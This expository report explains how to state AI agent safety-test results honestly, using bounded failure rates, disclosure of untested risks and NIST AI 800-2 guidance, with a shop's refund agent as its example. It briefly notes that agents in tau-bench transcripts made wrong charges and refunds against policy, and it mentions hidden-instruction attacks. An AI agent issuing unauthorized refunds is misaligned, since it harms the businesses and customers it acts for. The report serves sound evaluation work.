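Yu and colleagues recommend that every safety benchmark include a section on the risks it covers, the risks it excludes and its assumptions about real use. For example, if a test for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) excludes manipulation over several messages, its designers should say so. They also advise testers to write "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead of "probability". For the shop, the observed frequency is "no failures in 40 cases", which does not support the prediction that "the agent has a zero percent chance of failing".

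Li and colleagues propose that future agent-safety benchmarks report at least eight things:

1. the threats they consider and how much authority the agent has
2. whether the environment is synthetic, emulated, containerized or live
3. a measure that combines safety and usefulness
4. how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
5. harm scores weighted by severity
6. the variation between runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals
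7. how they checked a language model judge, if they used one
8. how closely the results track the models' general capability

The agent's authority and the environment matter especially, and Kaur's template lacks both. But the list omits the risks that a benchmark excludes. It also omits the number of cases, and not having that number was one of the problems Li and colleagues ran into. Several items also make sense only for a benchmark that many agents run. For example, the shop can't calculate how its results track general capability if it tests only one agent.

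Li and colleagues set a good example in one respect when they report their own results. They print an interval that extends to 7 percent next to each model's zero on InjecAgent.

Forms of this kind have a precedent in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In that 2018 paper, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document on its origin, contents and recommended uses. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a datasheet lists the conditions in which a component can operate. One of their questions is whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. A form for a test suite needs the same question, because a buyer may use the results to support a decision the suite's designers never considered.

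### A bounded claim in place of a zero

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) gives an example of careful wording. Zhu and Chang tested a method for detecting faulty components in a simulated decision system, not a language model agent. They also examined how often the method raises a false alarm about a healthy component, which they call a false admission. In a separate check on healthy components, it raised none in 20.

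With no false alarms in 20, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9 percent. This is below the 20 percent tolerance they had set before the run, so the method met the standard. They write, "The claim is bounded false admission under this sampling frame," where the sampling frame is the set of components and conditions they drew from. They add that the result doesn't mean the method has no false alarms, and that it is no guarantee for new kinds of component or changed conditions.

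Zhu and Chang also had to choose what to count. The 20 components appeared in 54 combinations of component and customer demand, again without a false alarm, and counting the combinations would give a bound of 5.4 percent. They base their claim on the 20 components because the combinations share them. The shop's owner must also choose whether to count the 40 cases or the smaller number of templates.

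The simulation had 24 components, but four of them never produced enough data for a fair comparison. Zhu and Chang count a decision not to score a component as part of the result. They want every report to show how many cases the testers planned, how many qualified and how many received a score. If five of the shop's 40 cases had crashed before the agent's first action, "35 of 35 passed" would be accurate but would leave out the crashes, while "40 planned, 35 scored, 35 passed" would show that five cases received no score.

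Another of Zhu and Chang's results shows why a rate should be reported with its test conditions. They set up a monitor that looks for changed conditions for one of three levels of demand. On fault-free data, it raised no alarms in 15 stretches at that level, and nearly all its alarms at the other two levels correctly reported that demand had changed. Reporting only that it raised an alarm in 29 of 45 fault-free stretches would make its false-alarm rate look like 64 percent.

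The weakest part of the protocol is the label "SAFETY CONFIRMED", which it outputs when the upper bound meets the tolerance. In this case the label describes a method that might still raise false alarms for one in seven healthy components. Zhu and Chang warn that a passed safety gate can create false assurance, and their table lists the conclusions each label doesn't allow. But someone will eventually copy the label without the table, so "False-alarm rate below 14 percent in this simulation" would have been safer.

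### Official and industry guidance

The main United States guidance is AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that the standards agency NIST released on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agents, and one of its three parts deals with analyzing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and not generalize a result beyond its intended scope.

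Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to warn evaluators against presenting a single run of an agent as proof of a reliable capability. The researchers run every task five times in their own work on agent reliability. They also want claims to distinguish between an agent that works with a person and one that works alone, as the last sentence of the shop's short statement does.

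They support the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. When they checked τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. The shop could usefully attach a few complete transcripts to the full statement, since nobody has yet read the conversations behind its 40 passes.

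NIST wrote its draft of AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends that the draft acknowledge readers without technical training, since insurers and certifiers increasingly use evaluation results. The international guide from NAAIMES instructs evaluators to define what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude, but it doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives owners no official wording for a result like "40 of 40 passed".

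AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a simpler format. It grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by the share of their responses that break its rules. One of the benchmark's designers told AIwire that the aim was a grade "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". However, the grades are generally relative to the observed safety of two reference systems. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons says the grading is not an absolute measure of safety. In 2024, the benchmark also covered only English and single exchanges.

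A relative grade helps a buyer choose between two chatbots but doesn't show whether either is safe enough for a particular job. If the reference systems often give harmful answers, a system can do better and still be unacceptable. Readers can mistake "Excellent" for proof of safety, just as they can "passed all safety tests", and the explanation of the grade is on another page.

MLCommons separates practice tests, which developers can use to tune a system, from the official test, which it runs itself. Any report of a pass should say which kind of test the system passed.

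### Will anyone read the caveats?

A sensible objection is that busy people skip long caveats. No study appears to have tested whether readers of AI test results take in statements like the shop's, so there is no direct evidence for either the objection or the full table. The owner can at least show the short version to a few colleagues and ask them whether anyone has tested the agent against attacks. If they say yes, the wording has not made it clear that no one has.

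Until there is better evidence, the best reply is to put the most important limit next to the claim. Zhu and Chang recommend pairing every headline claim with its nearest unsupported case. For "passed 40 of 40 cases", that case is the forbidden refund, because readers will assume a safety test covered it. The sentence "It passed all 32 ordinary refunds, but only two cases tested forbidden ones" is short enough for an email. Rarer gaps can go into the full version.

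Readers can also ask for the missing information. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights suggests that managers find out what the testers were trying to learn, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A buyer can ask any vendor these questions. Limits built into the payment system, such as required approval for each refund, protect the shop even if nobody reads the statement.

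### Does a list of gaps help attackers?

Disclosing what a test left out can help an attacker. If the shop announces that it never tested the agent against instructions hidden in order notes, a fraudster knows what to try first. Zhu and Chang raise the related concern that detailed test logs from real systems could expose sensitive behavior even if the statistics are sound.

Most of the shop's gaps are of little use to an attacker, though. For example, a customer can't easily exploit the fact that nobody tested time-outs during address changes. For gaps that an attacker could use, the owner can publish the category and withhold the details. The owner would write "not tested against attacks" in the public statement and give the payment company the list of attack types under a confidentiality agreement. Zhu and Chang likewise suggest access controls or aggregated data for real logs.

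Evaluators can also keep the test cases secret while disclosing what they cover. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private so that models can't train on them, and documenting what a benchmark measures. If even naming a gap would be dangerous, the owner should fix it or remove the tool involved before customers use the agent, because attackers can find the gap by trial and error.

### Doesn't someone have to say yes or no?

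The owner has to decide whether to switch the agent on, and an interval doesn't settle that. But the report can also give a yes or no to a narrower question than "Is it safe?", such as "Does the agent pay fewer than 20 percent of forbidden refund requests?" *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, describes evaluations of this kind, which check whether a system performs as claimed within stated limitations, and notes that they are better suited to yes-or-no findings.

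Kaur shows how to set the standard of proof. Let L be the cost of using an unacceptable agent divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the agent is unacceptable. Using the agent is then the cheaper choice, on average, if the result multiplies those odds by no more than

1/(L × O)

Suppose the shop's owner starts with even odds (O = 1) and using a bad agent would cost ten times as much as a needless delay. The odds then have to fall by a factor of at least ten. A clean run of the old suite divides the odds of the forbidden-refund fault by only 1.5, so the answer is no. A clean run of the redesigned suite would divide them by about 20, so the answer would be yes for this fault. If using the bad agent would cost 100 times as much as the delay, the answer would be no with either suite.

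The inputs are guesses, and an owner eager to launch could adjust them after seeing the result. Kaur therefore recommends publishing the decision criteria, the failure rates the test should detect and the sampling method before the decision. The shop can do this in a short, dated note. The final answer should also specify what the agent may do, as in "Yes, the agent may suggest refunds for a person to approve", because readers could take a bare "yes", like "passed all 40 safety tests", as proof of safety.
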